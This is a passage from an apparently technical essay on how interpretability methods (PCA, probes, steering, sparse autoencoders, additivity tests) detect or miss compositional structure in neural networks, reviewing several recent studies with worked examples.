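TRE and the theorem both begin with concepts that the experimenter has listed. Elmoznino and colleagues proposed a rival definition in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) that does not fix the parts beforehand. Let $Z$ be a model's vectors for a large sample of inputs, and let $K(Z)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs them, known as their Kolmogorov complexity. The definition assumes that this program first writes a string of symbols for each input, like a sentence, and then uses a function to turn the sentences into vectors. If $W$ is the full set of sentences, the degree of compositionality is

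$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)},$$

where $K(Z \mid W)$ is the length of the program that is still needed when the sentences are given. The score is high if the vectors take a lot of information to describe, but follow from their sentences by a simple function. Whatever symbols make the total description shortest count as the parts.

For example, suppose a model represents 100,000 pictures of coloured shapes, with ten colours, ten shapes and all 100 pairs equally common, and each distinct vector takes 1,000 bits to write down. Naming a pair takes about 6.64 bits, so the 100,000 sentences take about 664,000 bits. If the model adds a colour vector to a shape vector, the function stores 20 vectors, or 20,000 bits, and the score is about 684,000 / 20,000 = 34. If every pair has its own unrelated vector, the function stores 100 vectors, or 100,000 bits, and the score falls to about 764,000 /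 100,000 = 7.6.

The definition avoids the problem that an unrestricted rule creates for TRE by giving longer rules a lower score. It allows any rule, including one with products. A lookup table like Block's can reproduce every case, but it scores badly because it is so long.

However, no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Researchers can find a short description, but they usually cannot prove that no shorter one exists, so a low estimate of $C(Z)$ may only mean they have missed the right parts. The parts in the shortest description also may not match any concept a person would name. The imitation test that Uselis and colleagues applied to CLIP is a practical substitute, but the imitator receives the colours and shapes as inputs, so the experimenter again chooses the parts in advance.

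## Networks trained on known features: what each method overlooks

A search through a network's activations can miss parts of the computation that nobody thought to look for. Researchers can't count these omissions in a pretrained network, because they don't have a complete list of the functions it computes. They can instead choose the functions first, train a small network to compute them, confirm that it does so on new inputs, and check which functions a method finds.

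### An easy property and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The network had to report two properties through separate outputs:

$$\text{easy} = A, \qquad \text{hard} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2.$$

The easy property copies a single input. The hard one is 1 when an odd number of four other inputs are 1, so flipping any one of them changes its value. The remaining 27 inputs are noise. Lampinen and colleagues call the two properties features, but both are concepts in the sense used earlier, because the experimenters define them.

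The network learned both properties perfectly, as measured on new inputs. The researchers then measured how strongly the last hidden layer represents each one. They predicted the activation $\phi$ from the value of a property alone, by linear regression, and computed the share of the variance that this prediction explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi - \hat{\phi}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi - \bar{\phi}\|^2}.$$

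*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, puts the share at over 50% for the easy property and around 5% for the hard one.

A classifier can read two properties from an activation equally accurately even when one explains much more of the variance. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $(3e, h)$, where $e$ and $h$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. The easy property $e$ explains 90% of the variance and the hard property $h$ explains 10%, but a classifier can read both perfectly from the signs. Variance measures how far the activation moves when a property changes, and the next layer can compensate for a small movement with a large weight.

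### Two ways to represent XOR

Part of the difference arises because a network can represent a nonlinear property in several ways. The simplest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute it from "at least one" (OR) and "both" (AND), or from "only $X$" and "only $Y$":

| $X$ | $Y$ | XOR | (OR, AND) | (only $X$, only $Y$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
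| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

XOR is the first coordinate minus the second in the OR-AND code, and the sum of the two coordinates in the other code. The OR-AND code does not distinguish 01 from 10, and the other code does not distinguish 00 from 11, so no function can convert either code into the other. For a linear property such as the value of $A$, however, all the natural codes are linear transformations of one another.

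Both codes exist only to compute XOR, but if the four inputs are equally common, XOR explains only a third of the variance in either code. The other two thirds comes from differences between input patterns that have the same XOR value. A regression with a separate label for each of the four patterns would explain all the variance.

Lampinen and colleagues ran this broader regression on their networks, with one label for every pattern of the inputs relevant to the hard property. When a network had learned both properties at once, the easy one still explained much more variance. When they trained the network on the hard property first, the gap disappeared under this regression, and in some cases the hard property explained slightly more variance.

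XOR matters for compositional structure because the product code for binding described earlier is XOR with different labels. It separates red cubes and blue spheres from red spheres and blue cubes. A network that binds colours to shapes this way has to compute a nonlinear property as well as the two easy ones, colour and shape. An analysis that looks for large variance is therefore more likely to find "red" and "cube" than the property that binds them.

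### Learning order, prevalence and other causes

Networks usually learn simple properties first, and the properties they learn first tend to take up more of the variance. In this case, a linear readout could recover the easy property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it. The easy property's variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard property was improving fastest.

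A property's frequency in the training data separately affects how much variance it explains. When Lampinen and colleagues made one property of each kind true in 50% of the training examples and another true in 10%, the rarer one explained less variance, although the network learned all four perfectly. In transformers that output a sequence of answers, properties reported earlier usually explained more variance. Near the output, properties with more possible values also usually explained more. For example, a noun's identity explained more than whether it was singular or plural.

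The direction of the effect is hard to predict, so no fixed correction could undo it in every case. In pictures of single objects, convolutional networks without shortcuts between layers represented colour most strongly, while residual networks favoured shape, even though both learned colour first. With three objects per picture and only two answers per question, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape. They also represented the properties of one object more strongly than whether two others were the same or different, though this gap had nearly vanished by the last hidden layer. In the small networks with binary inputs, combining the Adam optimiser with moderate dropout even produced a slight preference for the hard property by the end of training.

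### What the analyses find

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, so it is the method most directly affected. A plot of the top two components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and almost no trace of the hard property. When the researchers kept only these two components, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy property but fell to chance on the hard one. Recovering the hard property took at least four components, and training on additional easy properties pushed it into still later ones.

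Representational similarity analysis compares two networks without matching up their units. It measures the distance between each network's activations for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two lists of distances. This can make two networks that compute the same function look like near opposites, as the XOR codes show. In the OR-AND code, 01 and 10 are at distance 0, and 00 and 11 are at distance $\sqrt{2}$. The other code swaps these two distances, and the remaining four are 1 in both codes, so the correlation is −0.79. Regression does a little better, since each code predicts a third of the variance in the other.

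The trained networks produced milder versions of this result. A network that computed both properties looked very similar to one that computed only the easy property, and very different from one that computed only the hard property. Some networks trained on the same hard properties looked less like each other than like a network trained on easy ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may affect comparisons between models and brains. Researchers making these comparisons often treat how well one person's brain activity predicts another's as the best score a model could reach. But two people could compute the same thing with incompatible codes, and a model could reach that score without computing it.

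Probes are less likely to miss a small signal, because a probe trained on labels for the hard property can give that signal a large weight. Such a probe must succeed at the last hidden layer of this network, because the network's own output is a linear readout of that layer. But the experimenter has to know which property to probe for, and the labels must not also fit an easier one. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the networks' activations, using labels that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well. When both were strong predictors, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy property.

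They also tested whether the directions they had found affect the output. For each property, they took the difference $\delta$ between the average activations with and without it, and added or subtracted multiples of $\delta$. This reversed the network's answers about that property without changing its answers about the other, except at extremely large multiples of the hard property's $\delta$. Smaller changes were enough to reverse answers about the hard property, as its lower variance would suggest.

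The result is less impressive if they made the change at the last hidden layer, where the regressions were done. The output score for the easy property is then $w \cdot \phi + c$, so adding $\delta_{\text{hard}}$ changes it by $w \cdot \delta_{\text{hard}}$. That is the difference in the average easy score between inputs with and without the hard property, which should be close to zero because the two properties are independent in the data. By the same reasoning, any accurate network will change its answer about the hard property after a large enough multiple of $\delta_{\text{hard}}$ is added. Making the change at an earlier layer would be a harder test.

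### Computing on encrypted parts

In these networks, a linear readout could still recover every property. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, to show that a system can compute with parts that are much harder to find.

Van Dijk and colleagues published a scheme in 2010 that works on whole numbers, and a simplified version fits in a few lines. Choose a secret odd number $p$, and encrypt a bit $m$ (0 or 1) as

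$$c = m + 2r + pq,$$

where $r$ is a small random number and $q$ is a large one. To decrypt $c$, take the remainder after dividing by $p$, and check whether it is odd. With $p = 101$, one encryption of 1 is $1 + 6 + 707 = 714$, and one encryption of 0 is $0 + 4 + 505 = 509$. Their sum is 1,223, which leaves a remainder of 11. This is odd, so the sum decrypts to 1, the XOR of the two bits. Their product is 363,426, which leaves a remainder of 28 and decrypts to 0, the AND of the two bits. Repeated steps make the random part grow, and complete schemes have a way to reduce it. With XOR, AND and a constant 1, one can build any logical function.

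A system like this could apply one rule to every combination of parts, including new ones, although no linear probe would find the parts in its activations. A complicated enough decoder would find them, but it could also extract parts from a table that gives each whole an unrelated code. Failing to find parts in the activations therefore cannot prove that a network lacks compositional structure, while a test on held-out combinations would still detect the system's success. Encrypted computation is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such limits may push learned networks towards simpler codes. The example shows what is possible in principle and gives no reason to think that language models work this way.

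### Simplified copies of a network

An analysis that keeps only the strongest parts of an activation should fail wherever a network depends on the weaker ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this on small two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. The trained models seem to do this by computing the nesting depth in the first layer and using it in the second.

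The tests used three kinds of new sequence: those with a familiar pattern of opening and closing but different bracket types, those with an unfamiliar pattern, and those with deeper nesting. The models were perfect or nearly perfect on the first two kinds and about 75% accurate on the third.

They then simplified the second layer's attention, which compares a vector for the current position (a query) with vectors for earlier positions (keys). They kept only the few directions in which these vectors vary most, and checked whether the simplified model made the same predictions as the original. With four directions, the two models agreed almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns but diverged considerably on unfamiliar ones. With eight directions, the simplified model failed on many brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. Someone who studied only the simplified model would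 conclude that the network generalises worse than it does.

Friedman and colleagues replaced the model's attention with a rule that looks only at the best match. The simplified model agreed with the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. The rule is closer to the algorithm a person would write, but it hides a weakness of the real network, whose attention spreads to other brackets.

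One explanation is that the researchers chose the directions from familiar sequences, which may not vary in the ways that matter for new ones. If so, including deeper sequences might help. But the best-match rule also diverged, even though it did not depend on any data, so this can't be the whole explanation. Friedman and colleagues also suggest that some properties needed for generalisation may be only weakly represented, as in the networks with easy and hard properties.

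The researchers found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but about equally well on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest for precise operations such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head that appeared to do this copying reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. All these models are small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Even so, a description of a network's parts needs testing on the held-out combinations it is supposed to explain.

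### Real differences and misleading conclusions

One could argue that the variance differences reflect real differences in what the network does, rather than a flaw in the methods. The network computes the hard property differently, a smaller perturbation changes that property, and later classifiers rely on it less. Representing a property strongly can also affect behaviour. According to *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, a 2025 paper on how models generalise across languages, models fail to recall a fact in another language when their activations separate the languages too strongly. The paper hypothesises that this happens when the language of a text is both easy to recognise and useful for the training task.

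Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this reply but point out that it does not make the usual inferences valid. This seems right. Principal component analysis correctly identifies which directions vary most, but it is a mistake to conclude that a property with 5% of the variance is unimportant when the network has a dedicated output for it that is perfectly accurate. For the same reason, finding "red" and "cube" but no sign of binding in the largest components is weak evidence that the network does not bind them.

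Changing the measure does not easily solve the problem. Similarity analyses based on angles instead of distances gave similar results. Ignoring variance would give noise directions the same weight as all others. In a network with two yes-or-no outputs, at most two directions in the last hidden layer can affect the answers. The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders, since their training rewards reconstructing the high-variance parts of an activation.

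Steering and ablation can confirm that a direction matters, but researchers usually use a regression or a component analysis to choose which directions to test. A strong push on one direction can also override a second mechanism that normally contributes, making the first appear to be the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and then looking for everything needed to produce it. This works well in their small network, because an unexplained output shows that something is missing. It is much harder in a language model, where nobody can list all the behaviours.

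### Combinations that ordinary prompts do not reveal

Behavioural tests can also miss structure. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on large red, large blue and small red circles, and held out small blue circles. As in the rectangle proof, training covers three of the four combinations. The model receives a vector that specifies colour and size, and a separate classifier checks whether the generated picture matches both.

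They saved copies of the model throughout training and requested a small blue circle from each in three ways:

- They gave the ordinary request.
- They strengthened the "blue" component inside the network.
- They exaggerated the request itself, for example by changing the colour values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

With ordinary requests, some of the five runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never succeeded. The other two methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. Park and colleagues describe this as a difference between competence and performance, cognitive scientists' terms for having an ability and using it in a given situation.

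Supplying the missing blue does not by itself explain the ability, because the same interventions failed before about 6,000 steps. Something in the network must have changed by then. Park and colleagues also took the request-processing component from the fully trained model and put it into earlier copies. In runs where ordinary requests eventually worked, these copies produced small blue circles from about the same point in training as with the other methods. The rest of the network could apparently already combine "small" and "blue", but the request did not yet activate the two concepts properly.

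The experiment shows that one natural way of asking can miss this ability. It does not show that input tests in general miss it, because exaggerating the request changes only the input. Each picture contains a single object, so the model did not have to bind anything.

The results on photographs of faces were similar. The model never learned to produce the held-out combination of "female" and "with hat" from ordinary requests in two million training steps, but internal interventions became much more successful after about 500,000. In another experiment, half of the training descriptions of red triangles left out the word "red", and the model tended to treat red as part of being a triangle. Exaggerated requests for a blue triangle still succeeded after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary requests failed in three of five runs even after 2,000.

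### Larger language models

Large language models can also answer each part of a question correctly but fail to combine the answers. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" It selected cases in which a model correctly named John Lennon as the performer and Yoko Ono as his spouse, but got the combined question wrong.

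Their evidence suggests that models usually identify Lennon in earlier layers and Ono in later ones. If Lennon appears too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. The researchers tested this by copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model more layers to work with. They did this at the last word of "the performer of Imagine" or at the last word of the question. The table gives the percentage of failed questions that at least one such copy corrected.

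| Model | Copy at "Imagine" | Copy at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.02 | 42.45 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32.44 | 36.07 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 38.81 | 47.16 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57.31 | 57.81 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66.33 | 56.43 |
| Pythia 12B | 63.17 | 61.82 |

A question counts as corrected if any pair of layers works, so these numbers are generous. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, and LLaMA 3 70B, with 80 layers, has 3,160, so it may score higher than the 8B model partly because it has more attempts. Biran and colleagues say that the method is not yet practical and that asking a model to write out its reasoning would be far more effective.

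The cause is also in dispute. Biran and colleagues suggest that copying an activation from a later layer back to an earlier one gives a delayed first step more time. *Layer-Order Inversion*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of question, proposes instead that the copying makes the model more likely to recall the final answer in its early layers. Both explanations imply that the model stores knowledge it fails to use, but only the first implies that it reaches the answer by combining two facts in order.

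In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden abilities in base models, which have had no special training in reasoning. They compared each base model with a version trained to reason step by step, and learned 5 to 15 steering directions per pair for operations such as checking a result. The base model then wrote the answers, while the reasoning model determined when to steer it and in which direction.

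Steering closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base model and the reasoning model when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement, which rewards a model's own successful answers, but only 11% when it was trained to imitate another model's reasoning. For the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement, steering raised the base model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 69.5% to 95.5%, while the reasoning model scored 97.2%. On a harder set, steering raised the base model's score from 61.1% to 81.8%, while the reasoning model scored 95.8%. Steering with random directions of the same length as the learned ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

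This is good evidence that ordinary prompting understated what the base models could do, but it is less direct than the evidence from small blue circles. The researchers trained the directions to reproduce the reasoning model's words, and that model was involved throughout. They also could not control which combinations of steps the base models had seen in pretraining.

Internal interventions sometimes do little better than a prompt. *LinEAS*, a 2025 paper on steering, learned separate interventions for concepts such as "elephant" and "football" and applied two at a time to a language model. The text contained both concepts in 19% of cases, compared with 17% when a prompt asked for both.

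## Testing whether identified features combine as predicted

Steering a model towards "elephant" and "football" at once rarely produced both concepts. If researchers know what each feature does alone, can they predict what several will do together?

An SAE's decoder adds up features, but the model's later layers are not linear, so the features' effects on the output may not add up. Two features can reinforce each other, or one can cancel the other. The set of active features can also change between closely related inputs, so knowing which features "shovel" activates may not be enough to predict which ones "yellow shovel" will activate.

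### Feature splitting and absorption

A concept doesn't always correspond to a single feature in an SAE. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, separate features for algebra and geometry may replace a single feature for mathematics. This is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found it in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, where one feature responded to words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another to words beginning with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a probe on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a second feature sharply improves the probe, the concept has probably split in two.

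This kind of splitting does little harm, because the two features together still cover the concept. Feature absorption is more serious, because it leaves gaps in a feature that seems to cover the concept by itself. It occurs when one concept implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. Suppose that the model represents "starts with S" by a direction $a$ and "short" by a direction $b$, at right angles and each of length one. The activation for "short" then contains $a + b$, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

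$$a + b = 1 \cdot a + 1 \cdot b = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The first way uses two features with a total strength of 2, while the second uses one feature with a strength of about 1.41. Both are exact, but SAE training penalises total strength to keep the number of active features low, so it favours the second. The "starts with S" feature then has to stay off for "short", although it is active for other words that start with S.

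Chanin and colleagues confirmed this cause using artificial activations built from four known directions. When the four directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When the second direction occurred only together with the first, the SAE's first feature switched off whenever the second direction was present, and its second feature represented the sum of the two directions.

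They also examined a real case in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. One SAE feature seemed to detect words starting with S but was inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a "starts with S" probe as the general feature's direction was, but the "short" feature was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the feature.

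Someone relying on the features' labels would wrongly expect ablating "starts with S" to affect "short" and ablating "short" to leave spelling unchanged.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had published. First letters are an unusually clear case, because each word implies its first letter without exception. Absorption should be less of a problem for "red" and "cube", because neither implies the other. But an SAE might have a "red" feature that stays off for fire engines, because fire engines are nearly always red.

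Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, try to prevent absorption by allowing a specific feature to be active only when its more general parent is active. They also show that activity alone does not reliably identify parents. In one of their SAEs, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever another feature responded to "Republican" or "Democrat". The usual test would count the political feature as a special case of the time feature. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to point towards the child's concept, which they estimate with a probe.

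### Steering one concept among four

Most steering studies measure only the concept being steered. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) also measured the effects on other concepts. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also control how strongly two concepts were correlated, for example by including more positive sentences about science. They tested Pythia-70M, which is very small, and Gemma-2-2B.

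They first measured how well SAE features separate the concepts, without changing anything in the model. The simplest score finds the feature most correlated with each concept and averages these correlations. For a more detailed picture, they used a set of disentanglement scores from earlier work. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of feature $i$ for predicting concept $j$. The first two scores are

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij} \log R_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_i R_{ij} \log R_{ij}.$$

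Here the importances in each sum are shares that add up to 1, and the base of the logarithm is the number of terms, so both scores run from 0 to 1. The disentanglement score $D_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ helps to predict only one concept. If there are four concepts and the feature is equally important for all of them, each share is 1/4 and the score is 0. The completeness score $C_j$ is 1 if only one feature helps to predict concept $j$, and falls as the importance is spread over more features. Two further scores measure whether a classifier can recover the concepts from the features (informativeness) and whether a simple classifier is enough (explicitness).

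All the SAEs scored high on every measure except completeness. Most features were tied to one concept, but the concepts were spread over many features, and probes typically needed about ten features to reach their best performance. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a concept's top feature might have too weak an effect, but would not disturb other concepts.

To test this, they set the feature to five times its highest value in the training data and let the rest of the model run. They then used a probe on the last layer to measure the change $\Delta_{ij}$ in the log-odds of concept value $j$ after steering the top feature for value $i$. The probe is a stand-in for the model's output, so the experiment falls just short of a behavioural test. It gives two more scores:

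$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ji}|}.$$

The sums cover only values of other concepts, so when $i$ is "news" they leave out "science" and "fantasy". Selectivity is high if the feature for $i$ affects little besides $i$, and independence is high if the features for other concepts have little effect on $i$. These are the average scores when the correlation between concepts was low, with the best score for any one feature or concept in brackets:

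| Type of SAE | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-k | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Trained on differences | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |

A ReLU SAE keeps every feature with a positive strength, while a top-k SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest. A third type is trained on the differences between pairs of activations.

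A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unrelated values together changed more than three times as much as the target. But if the sums include every value, each target has seven to nine unrelated values, so the target still changed two to three times as much as the average unrelated value. Steering therefore affected roughly the right concept, but with large side effects. Even with the best SAE in the table, the unrelated changes added up to slightly more than the intended one.

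The disentanglement scores had not predicted this. Similarly, the dax systems largely passed `is_modular` but failed `is_causal`.

Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once and compared the change with the sum of the changes from steering each one separately. The sums matched the combined effect almost exactly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98–1.00 for every SAE in the table, even when the concepts were highly correlated in the training data. They call features that combine in this way disjoint.

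Features can be disjoint without being selective. Suppose steering "science" raises the log-odds of science by 4 and of positive sentiment by 2, while steering "positive" raises them by 1 and 3, respectively. If steering both features together raises each log-odds by 5, their effects add exactly, even though each feature also affects the other's concept.

Selectivity may be poor because the features that best detect a concept in the input are not the ones that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found little overlap between the two groups. Some side effects may also reflect what the model has learned about language. If scientific writing is usually neutral in tone, pushing a model towards science might reasonably make positive sentiment less likely, even if the dataset's sentences avoid that correlation. The dataset is also narrow, with only four concepts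 and sentences from a single grammar.

### Whether a yellow shovel keeps the features of a shovel

Bolik and colleagues changed the input instead and recorded which features activated. If the bag-of-features view is right, "yellow shovel" should activate the union of the features that "yellow" and "shovel" activate separately, a property they call union consistency.

Suppose "shovel" activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4, "yellow" activates 5 and 6, and "yellow shovel" activates 1, 2, 5 and 7. The expected union has six features, and three of them are active. A standard measure of overlap, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of features in both sets by the number in either:

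$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{3}{7}.$$

The shovel has also lost two of its four features, so the loss rate is 50%.

Bolik and colleagues first tested whether SAEs can have union consistency. They generated artificial activations from 70 known directions and trained SAEs on them. They then compared the features active for a pair of directions to the union of the features active for each direction alone. The two sets matched closely if the SAE was wide enough.

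The tests on real models used prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", with up to five adjectives before each noun, and compared only the features active at the noun. Across 200 such sequences, the noun typically lost between 20% and 60% of its original features. The loss increased with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the network. The pattern was broadly the same in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

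Bolik and colleagues argue against some simple explanations for the lost features. A top-k SAE has to drop one feature whenever it gains another, so it could never pass this test, but other types of SAE also lost features. Feature directions overlap slightly, so adding "yellow" could push some shovel features below their thresholds by accident, but they consider this unlikely to account for the size and pattern of the losses. Absorption could replace a general feature with a more specific one, such as a feature for yellow tools, but SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost features in much the same way.

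The lost features had not always disappeared from the computation. Applying the same SAE to earlier layers showed that up to about 60% of the features lost in the middle layers had been active there, usually at the noun itself. At the layer where these features were lost, about 80% of them were close to their activation threshold at the noun, and few were strongly negative. A yes-or-no count treats a feature just below its threshold the same as one the adjective has strongly suppressed, so it may exaggerate how much the representation has changed.

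It is also debatable whether the noun should keep all its features. A language model's activation at "shovel" represents more than the word's meaning, because the model also uses that activation to predict what comes next. Some features in "This is a shovel" may represent that the noun directly follows "a", which is no longer true in "This is a yellow shovel". Others may represent what a shovel is likely to look like when nobody has described it. Losing these features would be correct. A useful comparison would be the number of features lost after adding a word that gives almost no information about the object, as in "This is a certain shovel".

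The experiment is therefore good evidence against the simple bag-of-features view of SAE features, but weaker evidence that the model fails to combine "yellow" and "shovel". The loss rate measures only whether the shovel's features stay active, not whether those for "yellow" appear. It also doesn't show that the lost features mattered for the output, since a model might answer every question about the shovel correctly with half of the shovel's original features inactive.

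In another experiment, Bolik and colleagues measured how similar two words are by the overlap between their sets of active features. They compared this overlap with human ratings of typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. For most categories, the correlation was close to zero. Even if individual features are easy to label, the number that two words share is a poor guide to how people relate the concepts.

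### The SAE Additivity Residual

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, used a behavioural test that changes the model's internal state to check directly whether the effects of features on the output add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest SAE features at one layer and ablated different subsets, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They then scored the model's output, for example by how much more likely the model was to produce the correct form of a verb than an incorrect one.

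Let $g(S)$ be the output when the model keeps only the features in subset $S$ out of the 16. An additive model predicts it as

$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i,$$

with one fixed effect $\theta_i$ for each feature. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variation in the output that even the best additive model leaves unexplained:

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\text{Var}\, g(S)}.$$

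Here every subset is equally likely. A value of 0 means that the effects add up perfectly, and 1 means that an additive model does no better than always predicting the average output. Two cases with only two features show how the score works:

| Features kept | Output, case 1 | Best additive fit | Output, case 2 | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| first only | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
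| second only | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first case, the output has mean 1.5 and variance 2.25. Each fitted value is wrong by 0.5, so the average squared error is 0.25 and $\text{SAR}_1$ is 0.25 / 2.25 = 1/9. In the second case, each feature raises the output by 1 when the other is absent and lowers it by 1 when the other is present, so its average effect is zero and the best fit is 0.5 everywhere. The average squared error and the variance are both 0.25, so $\text{SAR}_1$ is 1.

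The first case also shows that a low SAR does not guarantee a good prediction from features tested one at a time. Each feature alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so adding these effects predicts 2 when both are present, but the real value is 4. The additive model does better because it is fitted to all four outputs, including the one for both features. It gives each feature an effect of 2, the average of its effect when the other feature is absent (1) and when it is present (3). Adding the effects measured one at a time still puts the four outputs in the right order, which is enough to choose the subset with the largest effect.

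The second case is XOR again. Binding by products depends on this kind of interaction, so a high SAR is compatible with a reusable rule for combining parts. A low SAR doesn't establish such a rule, because features can have additive effects without corresponding to any concept that people would combine.

Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt. They fitted the additive model on 256 and tested it on the other 128. They did this for three language models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six tasks, giving 18 settings. The tasks were copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying who receives something, and comparing numbers. The median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so for a typical prompt the additive model explained about 92–98% of the variation.

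These results would mean little if arbitrary directions did equally well, so Ma and colleagues built a baseline by randomly mixing the 16 feature contributions into 16 new ones that spanned the same space and had the same total. The SAE features had a lower median residual than the mixed directions in all 18 settings, but the size of the difference varied. In Mistral, the medians were 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.120 for the mixed directions on verb agreement, but 0.065 and 0.066 on comparing numbers.

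This is good evidence that the choice of directions matters, but the baseline also had fairly low residuals, with medians between 0.024 and 0.178, so much of the additivity would exist without the SAE. The SAE may also have an advantage simply because only one feature affects the output, rather than because it separates concepts cleanly. A single feature's effects are additive by definition, since it has nothing to interact with, but random mixing would spread them over many directions, which could then interact.

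Additivity also depends on how much computation remains after the intervention. If the later layers acted as a single linear function (plus a constant), the residual would be exactly zero. Ma and colleagues compared early and late layers in nine cases, and the residual was lower at the later layer in eight of them. For copying names in Mistral, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The randomly mixed directions followed the same trend in eight of the nine cases. The 18 main settings all used fairly late layers, so their low residuals probably understate how much features interact when the intervention is made earlier in the network.

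To measure what the additive model misses, the researchers added a term for each pair of features. This improved the predicted ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. The pairwise model has 137 coefficients instead of 17, so some of the improvement could have come from its greater flexibility. But a model that used the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms instead did worse in every setting. Pairs of features therefore account for an important part of the interaction.

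The additive model did much worse in a steering experiment. Ma and colleagues applied 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B and measured the language model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions.

| Model of the combined effect | Share unexplained | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.642 | 0.587 |
| With pairs | 0.389 | 0.779 |

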